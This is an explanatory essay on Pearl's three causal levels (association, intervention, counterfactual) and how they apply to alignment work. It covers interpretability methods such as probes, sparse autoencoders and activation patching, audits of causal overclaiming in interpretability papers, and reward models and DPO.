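# Association, intervention and counterfactual as a roadmap for AI alignment research

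## What are the three levels of causal question, and why can a lower one not answer a higher one?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend, and to check whether they do. Many of its questions are about cause and effect. For example, if human raters tend to prefer a chatbot's longer responses, is length the reason, or does the chatbot write more on subjects it knows well? If a model refuses a dangerous request, would it still have refused if one sentence of the prompt had been different? *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), argues that causal interpretations in that field often go beyond the evidence, and that researchers should first determine which kind of causal question their evidence can answer.

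The classification it recommends comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Other writers call these levels layers, or rungs on a ladder.

| Level | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | What does seeing X tell us about Y? | Do raters approve of long responses more often than short ones? |
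| 2. Intervention | What happens to Y if someone sets X? | Would approval rise if the developers made every response long? |
| 3. Counterfactual | What would Y have been in this very case, had X been different? | The rater rejected this short response. Would she have approved a long one? |

According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Anyone who can answer every counterfactual question can also answer questions about interventions, and an observation is the case where nobody intervenes. Answering a higher-level question from lower-level information is harder, and a precise account of what the three kinds of question are about helps explain why.

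### Structural causal models

That account is the structural causal model. It consists of background factors that the model does not explain (also called exogenous variables, or noise), the variables it does explain, an equation that gives each explained variable's value from its causes and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. No variable may be a direct or indirect cause of itself. All the randomness is in the background factors, so their values and the equations together determine everything else.

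*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates all three levels with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of these, 95% develop high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. A patient who takes it survives if she is resistant and dies if she is not. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

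A level 1 probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the background settings that produce the event. Here the hospital's records would show that 74% of treated patients survived, compared with 32% of untreated patients, which makes the drug look excellent.

At level 2, the model needs an operation that represents acting on the system. Pearl writes it do(X = x), which means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations and the background distribution unchanged. This cuts X off from its usual causes, as a randomised trial does by assigning the drug by coin flip. Under do(drug), only the resistant quarter survive, so survival is 25%. Under do(no drug), it is 40%. The drug kills more people than it saves, but it looks beneficial in the records because doctors give it mostly to patients who were likely to live anyway. Resistance is a confounder, a common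 cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. It raises both the chance of a prescription (through the blood pressure) and the chance of survival.

Level 3 questions are about particular cases, such as whether the drug would have saved the patients who went untreated and died. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for answering them in three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

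1. Infer the background factors from what actually happened. About 48% of all patients go untreated and die, and only about 1% of all patients do so while being resistant. Learning that a patient is in this group therefore lowers the probability that she is resistant from 25% to 2.2%.
2. Change the variable: replace the equation for the drug with "takes it".
3. Recompute the outcome with the altered equations and the updated background factors. Treated patients survive only if they are resistant, so the answer is 2.2%.

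The intervention gave 25% and the counterfactual gives 2.2%, and the whole difference comes from the first step. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* points out that this step also takes the most computation, because it means working backwards from the outcome to the inputs that led to it. A counterfactual also requires more knowledge than an intervention. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, stresses that it requires both the exact form of the equations and the distribution of the background factors; someone without either may still be able to work out average effects, but not what would have happened in a given case.

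### Two models that agree on every observation

In the drug example we knew the equations, but usually people have only data. Let X = 1 mean that a response is long and Y = 1 mean that the rater approves of it, and let U be a fair coin. Here are two models of how length and approval come about.

- **Shared cause:** X = U and Y = U.
- **Length effect:** X = U and Y = X.

In the shared-cause model, U might be the chatbot's knowledge of the subject. When it has that knowledge, its responses are both long and good, and the rater approves of them for their quality, regardless of length. In the length-effect model, the rater approves because the response is long.

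Both models produce the same records, in which half the responses are long and approved and the other half are short and rejected. Now suppose the developers make every response long. In the shared-cause model, do(X = 1) replaces the equation for X but Y still equals U, so the probability of approval stays at 1/2. In the length-effect model, Y equals X, so the probability of approval rises to 1.

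Collecting more records would not distinguish the two models. They agree on the whole probability distribution, so they would fit even an infinite sample equally well.

The absence of a correlation does not rule out a causal effect either. Bareinboim and colleagues also build a model in which X and Y are statistically independent even though X affects Y. If X is response length and Y is approval, the records show no association between them, yet making every response long raises approval from 1/2 to 3/4. This is because the chatbot normally keeps its answers short in exactly the situations where length would have helped.

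*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures in bits how much causal information is missing from observational data. In one family of models, n variables are always equal because one is a coin flip and each of the others copies some other variable. The copying can follow any of n^(n−1) rooted trees, all of which look the same to an observer. With ten variables, there are a billion possible models, and identifying the right one takes about 30 more bits. In another family, with two layers of m variables each, a learner who only observes has at most a 2^(−m²) chance of getting all the intervention answers right, whatever the sample size, while m well-chosen experiments are enough to determine all of them. Emadi designed these families to make the gap large, so the numbers show how large it can get and are not estimates for a typical system.

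### Two models that agree on every experiment

Experiments distinguish the shared-cause model from the length-effect model, but they do not distinguish the next two models. Let X and U be independent fair coins.

- **Indifferent raters:** Y = U.
- **Divided raters:** Y = X xor U, where xor gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

U stands for some trait of the rater. Indifferent raters approve or reject for reasons unrelated to length. Divided raters judge only by length. Those with U = 0 approve only long responses, and those with U = 1 approve only short ones. Each row of the table has probability 1/4.

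| X | U | Y if raters are indifferent | Y if raters are divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In observational data, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time in both models. Experiments also give the same results in both models. Under do(X = 1) or do(X = 0), the probability of approval is one half, since Y is either U or the reverse of U. Setting Y leaves X equally likely to be 0 or 1, and setting both variables leaves no outcome to measure. In either model, a developer who tested length on a million raters would correctly report that it has no average effect on approval.

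Suppose the response was short and the rater rejected it, so X = 0 and Y = 0. Would she have approved a long one? In both models, the observation implies U = 0. To find the answer, we keep U = 0 and change X to 1. With indifferent raters, Y = U = 0, so the probability of approval is 0. With divided raters, Y = 1 xor 0 = 1, so the probability is 1. The two models' predictions are the same for everything that anyone could observe or bring about by setting X and Y, but they are opposite for this rater.

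Bareinboim and colleagues present essentially the same pair as a medical trial in which a patient took a treatment and died. In one model she would have died anyway; in the other she would have lived if the doctors had left her alone. Emadi puts many such pairs side by side and finds that the missing information grows in step with their number, even for someone who already knows the result of every possible experiment of this kind. (Some writers doubt that questions like this have a testable answer at all.)

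In Pearl's gambling version, a player wins a dollar for guessing a coin flip correctly and loses a dollar otherwise. Either guess wins half the time, so experiments show no effect of the guess. Yet a player who has just won can be sure that the other guess would have lost, because she knows the rules of the game. She could not have learned this from any number of experiments on guesses and winnings.

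### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that examples like these are the normal case. Their theorem uses the idea of collapse. A higher level collapses to a lower one, for a given model, if every model that matches all its lower-level probabilities also matches all its higher-level ones. If level 2 collapsed to level 1, correlations would be enough to answer every question about interventions, and if level 3 collapsed to level 2, experiments would be enough to answer every counterfactual question.

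The Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the levels almost never collapse. Formally, the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero within the space of all structural causal models over the same variables, where models that agree on every counterfactual count as one. A set of measure zero takes up no volume, just as a line drawn across a square takes up no area. Exceptions may exist, but a model picked at random from any smooth distribution over that space would have probability 0 of being one.

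The two steps of the hierarchy differ in whether this limit has exceptions. Between levels 1 and 2 it has none, because every model has a rival that produces the same observations but different results under intervention. If the variables in the original model depend on each other, the rival can have a single background factor that drives all of them, with none affecting any other. The shared-cause model is such a rival to the length-effect model. If the variables don't depend on each other, the rival can add an effect that leaves no trace in the observations, as in the case where length helped but there was no sign of it in the records.

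The rule that level 2 cannot answer level 3 questions has exceptions, including the length-effect model. In that model's experiments, a long response always wins approval and a short one never does, so the results determine what would have happened in any single case had the length been different. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that models with no randomness at all are exceptions for the same reason.

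With some randomness, models that agree on every experiment can usually still disagree about counterfactuals. Ibeling and Icard show this with a small construction that also works for the raters. At first, all the raters are indifferent to length, and half approve every response while half reject every response. A small share ε of all raters is then moved from each half to form two equal new groups, one that approves only long responses and one that approves only short ones. The new groups cancel out in every experiment, so the experimental results stay the same, but the probability that the rejected short response would have been approved had it been long is now 2ε. As ε grows from 0 to 1/2, the indifferent raters turn into the divided ones.

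"Almost always" assumes that systems are drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Real systems are not, and engineers in particular like to build deterministic ones, which is where the exceptions are. Ibeling and Icard reach a similar conclusion without relying on probabilities over models. They show that the models for which experiments settle all counterfactuals form a "meager" set, which means a set that is negligible in a topological sense rather than a probabilistic one. No statistical test could confirm that a system belongs to this set, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment, so someone who believes that a system is an exception needs a reason that comes from outside the data.

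Often such a reason exists. The theorem is about a reasoner who has data but does not know the mechanisms. Bareinboim and colleagues say that people who do know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics or parts of molecular biology, can compute the answer to any causal question directly. The developers of a neural network have all of its equations, but they do not have the equations of the rater or of the world in which the network will operate. Pearl concluded that a machine learning system which optimises some property of observed data remains at level 1, whatever the property is. Reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to score responses, are an obvious place to test that claim.

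Under the theorem, lower-level data may still answer some higher-level questions, fully or in part. Suppose experiments show that long responses win approval 90% of the time and short ones 20%. Then the share of cases in which a long response would win approval and a short one would not must lie between 70% and 80%. In the two-coin example, the same reasoning only places the corresponding share between 0% and 50%.

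### Identifiability: how assumptions carry data upward

People usually have only partial knowledge of the mechanisms. The theory of causal inference deals with this case, and its central term is "identifiable". A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that satisfy all the assumptions and fit all the evidence but give different values for the quantity. Each of the two pairs of coin models meets these conditions when no assumptions are made.

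The commonest kind of assumption is a causal diagram, a drawing with an arrow from each variable to those whose equations use it. The diagram leaves out the form of the equations. It can still be enough. In the drug example, suppose a statistician has the hospital records and knows only that doctors decide by blood pressure and chance, and that neither the drug nor survival affects blood pressure. Everything that links the prescription to survival, apart from the drug's own effect, then runs through blood pressure. She can compare treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure, and weight each comparison by how common that blood pressure is among all patients:

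P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

Here z runs over the values of the variable she adjusts for. About 24% of patients have high blood pressure, and all the patients in this group who take the drug survive. Among the other 76%, only 1.6% of those who take it survive. The weighted average is 25%, the same as do(drug) gave. For no drug, the same sum gives 40%. The drug therefore lowers survival, the opposite of what the raw records suggested. She has obtained this level 2 answer from level 1 data, without running a trial or measuring resistance.

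The method needs overlap, which means every relevant combination of features must have some chance of appearing in the data. The first pair of coin models lacks it. Even if the developers record the confounder U, the chatbot's knowledge of the subject, they can't compare long and short responses at the same level of knowledge, because X always equals U and so there are no long responses on unfamiliar subjects. Knowing the diagram would settle the matter. The probability of approval under do(X = 1) stays at 1/2 if no arrow runs from length to approval, and is 1 if the arrow is there and nothing else connects the two.

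Even with a causal diagram, observations may not determine the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same diagram, in which X affects Y and a hidden factor affects both. The models produce identical observations, but the probability of Y = 1 under do(X = 1) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. Emadi measures the information missing between level 1 and level 2 in bits. With a known diagram, independent background factors and overlap, almost none is missing, however many variables there are. With hidden common causes, the missing information can keep growing with the number of variables. The effect of X on Y may still be identifiable despite a hidden confounder if X affects Y only through an intermediate variable that researchers can measure and that the hidden factor does not directly affect. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions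 that contain do, yields a formula for the effect whenever the diagram and the data determine one.

Assumptions can likewise let experimental results answer level 3 questions. In the rater example, the developers might assume that making a response longer never turns approval into rejection. This rules out raters who approve only of short responses. Since the experiments showed no average effect, raters who approve only of long responses must be equally common, so there are none of those either. Only the model in which raters are indifferent to length remains, and under it the rejected short response would have been rejected at any length. The assumption therefore narrows the probability that a longer version would have been approved from anywhere between 0 and 1 to exactly 0.

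The assumption that no rater ever prefers a short answer is strong, and the experiments can't show whether it is true, since they would have come out the same if the raters had been divided. Ibeling and Icard prove more generally that observations and experiments cannot verify any assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from them. The developers' answer about the rejected response is therefore only as good as their grounds for making the assumption.

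## Who has sorted alignment methods by level, and do the sorters agree?

Since 2018, several research groups have used Pearl's levels to sort work on making AI systems safe or understandable. They agree on what the levels are because they took their definitions from Pearl. But they have sorted different things, including questions, training methods, safety concepts and published claims, and they sometimes put the same method at different levels.

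### From questions to methods

Karim, Mishra and colleagues made an early proposal in *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018), published the same year as Pearl's paper. They objected that researchers defined interpretability by its tools, and argued that questions define a science. Astrophysics, for example, is the study of what stars are made of, not the study of spectroscopes. They listed questions people might ask about a classifier and gave most of them a level. "Which features are most important?" is at level 1. A level 2 question is how the output changes if we force a feature to take a value that never occurs in the data, and a level 3 question is how it would have changed if a feature had been absent.

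They also sketched a procedure for moving up the levels. Researchers would train an accurate model, keep the features that correlate strongly with the output, use causal modelling to find which of those are causes, and ask counterfactual questions about the causes only. Filtering by correlation first is risky because it can remove a real cause. For the chatbot that kept its answers short exactly where length would have helped, the procedure would discard length at the start, and no later step would restore it.

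Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, sorted training methods by level. Their main example is a classifier that tells sea turtles from tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles show blue water, so a model trained to minimise its average error learns to rely on the background. Liu and colleagues place this ordinary training at level 1, and they connect it to techniques for adapting large pretrained models, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. At level 2 they put methods that break the link between animal and background, for example by giving more weight to the rare photographs of sea turtles on land, or by making the kind of adjustment the statistician made for blood pressure. Level 3 holds methods that generate counterfactual images, separate direct from indirect effects, or match parts of a network to the variables of a causal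 model.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, appears at both the intervention and counterfactual levels. Suppose a developer copies each animal photograph and gives the copies randomly chosen backgrounds. Liu and colleagues first compare this to a randomised trial, because it makes the background independent of the animal across the whole dataset. Later they describe it as counterfactual, because each new picture shows what a particular photograph would have looked like with a different background. They show that both descriptions can lead to the same training objective, so the training procedure alone doesn't determine the level. The level also depends on whether the question is about the dataset or a single picture.

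Also in 2023, the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members work at Google DeepMind, Oxford and elsewhere, published a series of Alignment Forum posts called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) covered similar ground that July in a conference tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*. The group sorted models, not alignment methods. *Causality*, the second post (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, 2023), divides models into nine kinds by the
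type of question they can be used to answer (correlational, interventional or counterfactual) and the number of agents they contain (none, one or several).

They also argued for the highest level, counterfactuals, because defining harm, intent and fairness requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In the opening post, *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues hoped that a causal theory would help regulators decide what counts as sufficient evidence of safety. If they are right about the definitions, a developer who has only correlations or average effects needs further assumptions before claiming that a system did no harm.

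### Sorting claims and evidence separately

The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed classification. It assigns each method one level for the conclusion researchers want to draw and another for what their evidence shows. Its main table covers three ways of studying activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output.

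- A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of "features", only a few of which are active at a time.
- An **auto-interpretability explanation** is a description, written by a language model, of the kind of text that activates a feature.
- **Circuit discovery** is the search for a small set of components that produces some behaviour, often by switching components off, which researchers call ablation.

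| Method | Conclusion that researchers want | Level | What the evidence shows | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts | 3 | The features reconstruct the activations in the training data with few active at once | 1 |
| Auto-interpretability explanations | The feature corresponds to the concept in the description | 3 | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text | 1 |
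| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | 3 | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | 2 |

Sparse autoencoders are at level 1 because training one only involves recording activations and finding a compact description of them. Many different sets of features may describe the activations about equally well. Good descriptions of the features do not solve this problem. Joshi and colleagues cite Heap and others (2025), who found high auto-interpretability scores even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

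Joshi and colleagues also put probes at level 1. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes can show that the activations contain certain information, but finding out whether the network uses it takes an intervention. For example, probes can read parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, with more than 97% accuracy. When Elazar and others (2021) removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, which showed that it made little use of that information.

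Joshi and colleagues use a chatbot's refusals to show what researchers may conclude at each level. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

| Level | Question | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do certain activations correlate with refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it |
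| 2 | Can we induce refusal by changing the activations? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks |
| 3 | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, what change to the activations would have caused refusal? | In this run, the change would have caused refusal | The same change would work on other inputs |

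The level 1 result is weak because an earlier layer may contain a confounder, some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. Intervening on these activations deals with that problem. But conclusions don't get broader at higher levels, since the level 2 result is an average over many prompts and the level 3 result is about a single run. A developer can't use any of the three rows to predict whether the model will resist next month's jailbreaks without assuming that new prompts resemble the old ones in the relevant way.

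Evidence at the right level can also be insufficient. If ablating a circuit changes a behaviour, that is level 2 evidence about the circuit, but ablating a different circuit might have had the same effect. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap and treat it as separate from a mismatch between levels.

### A method has a level only relative to a system

Some of the disagreements disappear once we ask which system a question is about. Liu and colleagues imagine a lender whose model rejects an applicant with a part-time job. She asks what would have happened if she had worked full-time.

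If she is asking about the model, the lender can change one field in her application and run the model again. The lender has all of the model's equations, so if none of them involves chance, the result is an exact counterfactual, a level 3 answer about the model. It is not a level 3 answer about the applicant, because if she had really taken a full-time job, her income would probably have been higher too, and the edited application leaves it unchanged. The model's equations also don't help determine whether she would have repaid the loan, because repayment depends on her life and the economy.

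Karim and colleagues ask questions with the same ambiguity. They say that causal modelling is needed to work out how forcing a feature to take a new value would change the "class output". This is true if "class output" means the real class, such as whether a patient is ill. If it means the classifier's prediction, anyone with access to the classifier can enter the new value and see the resulting prediction.

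Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Joshi and colleagues put it at level 1 because, they argue, nobody has intervened on the process that generated the data. Yet some attribution methods alter the input and record how the output changes, and the same paper classes doing this with a prompt as level 2. Both placements make sense if the first is about the world the data came from and the second is about the network.

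At least four systems matter for alignment: the human rater, the network's forward pass (its computation from one input to one output), the training run, and the world in which people use the model. Activation patching is an intervention on the forward pass. It replaces an activation in one forward pass with its value from another and measures the change in output. It does not show which training examples gave the patched component its role, because it involves no retraining on changed data. It is also not an experiment on the model's users.

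The difference between a trained model and a training run also matters for agents. Hammond and colleagues separate interventions that an agent can adapt to from those it cannot. In their example, Mr Jones decides when to water his lawn. If he hears about a change to the grass before he decides, he may choose a different rule for using the sprinkler; otherwise he keeps his old rule. Similarly, changing a finished model's surroundings tests the behaviour it has already learned, but the same change during training might have produced a model that behaves differently. The developer sets the same variable to the same value in both cases, so the do() notation also needs to specify the system.

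In the sequence's fourth post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as the system and leave out the inside of the network. They use a causal diagram to work out which variables the agent has reason to control. For example, Mr Jones has reason to control the greenness of his grass, and can do so. He would also benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler does not affect it. He would gain nothing by controlling whether the newspaper arrives. These conclusions are about interventions and are only as reliable as the diagram.

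Someone also has to choose the variables. A reader of Hammond and colleagues' post objected that observers may divide up the world differently. The reader's example was a cube painted with a fine mix of red and blue, which a person sees as violet but a sensor does not. Someone agreed in reply that the variables act as a frame of reference, and added that each needs well-defined ways to observe and set it. Given those, anyone who runs the experiment should get the same result. In a neural network, an activation is easy to set, because a researcher can change it to any number. Honesty and refusal are much harder to set, because researchers would first have to agree on which changes to the activations count as setting them.

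The table below sorts the main methods by system, claim and evidence, with the level in brackets. The claims are typical, and a more careful researcher could use the same method to support a weaker one.

| Method | System | Typical claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Rater | Raters approve because of this property (2) | Which responses raters preferred (1) |
| Probe | Forward pass | The model uses this concept (2) | The concept can be read from the activations (1) |
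| Sparse autoencoder | Forward pass | The features are the model's own concepts (3) | The features reconstruct the activations (1) |
| Activation patching or ablation | Forward pass | This component is the mechanism (3) | Changing it alters the output on the tested prompts (2) |
| Steering, which adds a vector to the activations | Forward pass | This vector represents honesty (3) | Adding it shifts the output (2) |
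| Interchange intervention, which tests a causal abstraction by swapping activations | Forward pass | The network computes its answer as a simple causal model does (3) | Swaps change the output as the simple model predicts (2) |
| Counterfactual evaluation with an edited prompt | Forward pass | The model would have answered differently in this case (3) | The answer to the edited prompt (2, or 3 if nothing is random) |
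| Data augmentation | Training run | Random backgrounds stop the model from relying on the background (2) | A comparison of models trained with and without them (2) |
| Incentive analysis | Agent and environment | The agent has reason to control this variable (2) | An assumed causal diagram (no data) |
| Safety benchmark | World in deployment | Releasing the model will do little harm (2) | Behaviour on a sample of prompts (1) |

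### Is there a principled line between levels 2 and 3?

For a study of published papers, Joshi and colleagues wrote a codebook that lists the highest level of evidence each interpretability method can provide.

| Level | Methods in the codebook |
|---|---|
| 1 | Linear probing; recording activations; finding which sparse autoencoder features are active; inspecting attention weights; principal component analysis and similar summaries; correlation analysis |
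| 2 | Activation patching; causal tracing (systematic patching across positions); ablation; steering vectors; interchange interventions; direct edits to the weights |
| 3 | Counterfactual patching for one particular prompt; causal scrubbing; tests that a component is necessary; proofs that a mechanism is unique |

Placing causal scrubbing at level 3 and interchange interventions at level 2 is hard to justify, because both methods swap activations between inputs and judge the result over many swaps. In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, moves an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output is what a simple causal model predicts. In causal scrubbing, the researcher hypothesises which parts of the computation matter, replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference,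 and checks whether the behaviour persists.

Joshi and colleagues place interchange interventions at level 2 because the method tests for a regularity across pairs of inputs and omits the step of inferring the background factors of a particular run and holding them fixed. (Researchers dispute whether a network with known equations needs that step.) Causal scrubbing omits the step too, so by the paper's own criterion it also belongs at level 2. Elsewhere in the paper, Joshi and colleagues cite the work that introduced causal scrubbing among methods that provide level 2 evidence. The codebook describes scrubbing as a test of whether a mechanism "fully explains" a behaviour, which is a more ambitious claim than most patching studies make but does not raise the level of the evidence.

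The paper also includes a checklist for researchers, which lists interchange interventions at level 3. Liu and colleagues likewise assign level 3 to closely related work in which developers train a network to imitate a causal model's counterfactual behaviour.

Similar conflicts arise over the wording of claims. The codebook lists "the model encodes X" as a level 3 claim, while the checklist lists it as level 1. The codebook also puts "the circuit" at level 3 because the definite article suggests that there is only one. But when Joshi and colleagues discuss uniqueness, they call this an identification gap, not a mismatch of levels. These choices matter because they then count how often researchers claim more than their evidence supports.

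### How often do claims go beyond the evidence?

The count comes from a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Coders recorded the level of each claim's method and the level its wording implied. Of the 185 claims with a method to classify, 53.5% used wording above the level of the evidence (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 41.1% of the 185, typically because a paper reported a patching result in words such as "the circuit". It was two levels for 12.4%, as when a paper used a probe to claim that a model "encodes" something.

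The rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts does not seem to be the reason for the gaps. The type of paper mattered more. On average, 64% of the claims in a circuit discovery paper had a gap, compared with 35% in applied papers. One of Joshi and colleagues' examples of good practice is a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models with probes. It reports how well the probes work and makes no claim about what the model computes, so level 1 evidence is enough.

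Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, extracted the claims and assigned the levels under human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. Their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the claim, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Joshi and colleagues had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, which agreement on the level of the claim did not meet. All seven models agreed on the level of the claim in only about a third of cases.

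The confidence interval accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of coder, so it understates the uncertainty. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, depending on which model coded them. Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in 42% of claims with the fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the original coding.

Joshi and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, dropping 12 gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, which lowered the rate to 47%. They did not report how the rate would change if "encodes" counted as level 1 throughout, as it does in their checklist. The original coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" had the same level as "encodes".

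The study gives reasonable evidence that strong causal wording is common in these papers, but the rate depends heavily on how the coder interprets a few words. It does not show that the papers' findings are wrong. One paper used to illustrate the problem included a claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have since replicated that paper's findings.

### Do researchers state their assumptions?

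Assumptions can justify a claim above the level of its evidence, as they did for the statistician, but readers can check those assumptions only if researchers state them. In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for such stated assumptions in interpretability research.

Lin and Liu first examined ten papers, chosen to cover several methods and well-known results. None had a section on identification assumptions, meaning the conditions under which the evidence would establish the causal claim. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four did not state any. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, although three included sensitivity analyses. Lin and Liu found that eight papers relied wholly or partly on a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect,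 instead of explaining why that measure supports the causal claim. The other two were critiques of such measures.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders, and again report that none had a section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, so they could not have found such a section in the main text. The larger audit shows only that the abstracts do not mention one. The evidence about full papers comes from the first ten, which a single coder assessed.

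On a similar scale, the two coders' agreement was 0.56 on the kind of claim in the abstract, 0.52 on whether the paper tested its assumptions, and only 0.26 on whether it disclosed them. Lin and Liu take the low score on disclosure as a sign that papers do not state their assumptions clearly enough for readers to find them. It could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little to judge. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of 30 papers as substituting a measure of success for an argument, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

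Their case for disclosure does not depend much on these counts, because later research has shown that some unstated assumptions were false. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often assume that the features are the model's basic units. Leask and others (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. They also found that they could break down features of the larger autoencoders into combinations of other features. The "basic units" a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the size of the autoencoder.

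Lin and Liu propose that papers say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should then list the assumptions and explain, for each one, how it could be tested or what evidence would count against it, and how the conclusions would change if it failed. They apply this to a 2023 study by Wang and others, who used activation patching to find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 that identifies the recipient in sentences such as "Mary gave a book to". The proposal would have required Wang and others to state three assumptions: that they had found every pathway involved, that patching did not activate parallel pathways, and that their measure of the output captured the behaviour they wanted to explain. A year later, Makelov and others showed that the second assumption can fail, because patching can produce the expected change through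 a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Some researchers would reply that interpretability is engineering, and that a method that works needs no causal argument. Lin and Liu answer that these researchers can omit the list of assumptions if they also avoid causal language.

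## Is preference learning confined to association?

Preference learning trains a model on people's choices between responses. Its level in Pearl's hierarchy depends on how the developers obtained those choices. Pearl places systems that optimise a property of observed data at level 1, which would include preference learning because the model is trained only on records of who chose what. But randomised experiments provide level 2 evidence, and developers fit the same formula to comparisons from experiments as to comparisons from chat logs, so nobody can tell the level from the fitting procedure.

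### How developers fit a reward model

For each prompt x, a rater sees two responses and picks one. Developers usually assume that every response y has a score r(x, y), called its reward, and that the rater's choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%.

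The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers adjust it to minimise this loss, where y_w is the winning response in each comparison and y_l the losing one:

Loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is small when the model gives winners much higher rewards than losers. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so the data can only determine the differences between those rewards.

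Developers then train a chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, restate the derivation. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the chatbot gives response y, π_ref(y | x) the same probability for the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The chatbot that strikes the best balance satisfies

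r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from the other's. Developers can put the remaining expression into the loss and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly. DPO uses the same data and Bradley-Terry assumption as a reward model, so a confounder in the comparisons is just as much a problem for DPO.

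The assumption that scores can represent preferences can also be wrong. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that preferences can form cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle.

### When a preference rate is a causal effect

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe each comparison as an experiment. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the rater's label L is the outcome, with L = 1 if she prefers the first response. They write L(x; y, y′) for the label she would give if someone showed her prompt x with responses y and y′. Its average over all raters is P(L = 1 | do(x, y, y′)), a level 2 quantity.

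Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call these "what if" questions counterfactual because L(x; y, y′) is defined for each individual rater. But they estimate an average. In the earlier example, a reward model fitted to averages would give long and short responses the same reward whether the raters were indifferent or divided.

Three assumptions make the average equal to the preference rate in the data:

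- **Consistency:** the label a rater gives to the comparison she sees is the label she would have given if someone had assigned it to her.
- **No confounding:** which comparison a rater sees is independent of how she would judge any comparison.
- **Overlap:** every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

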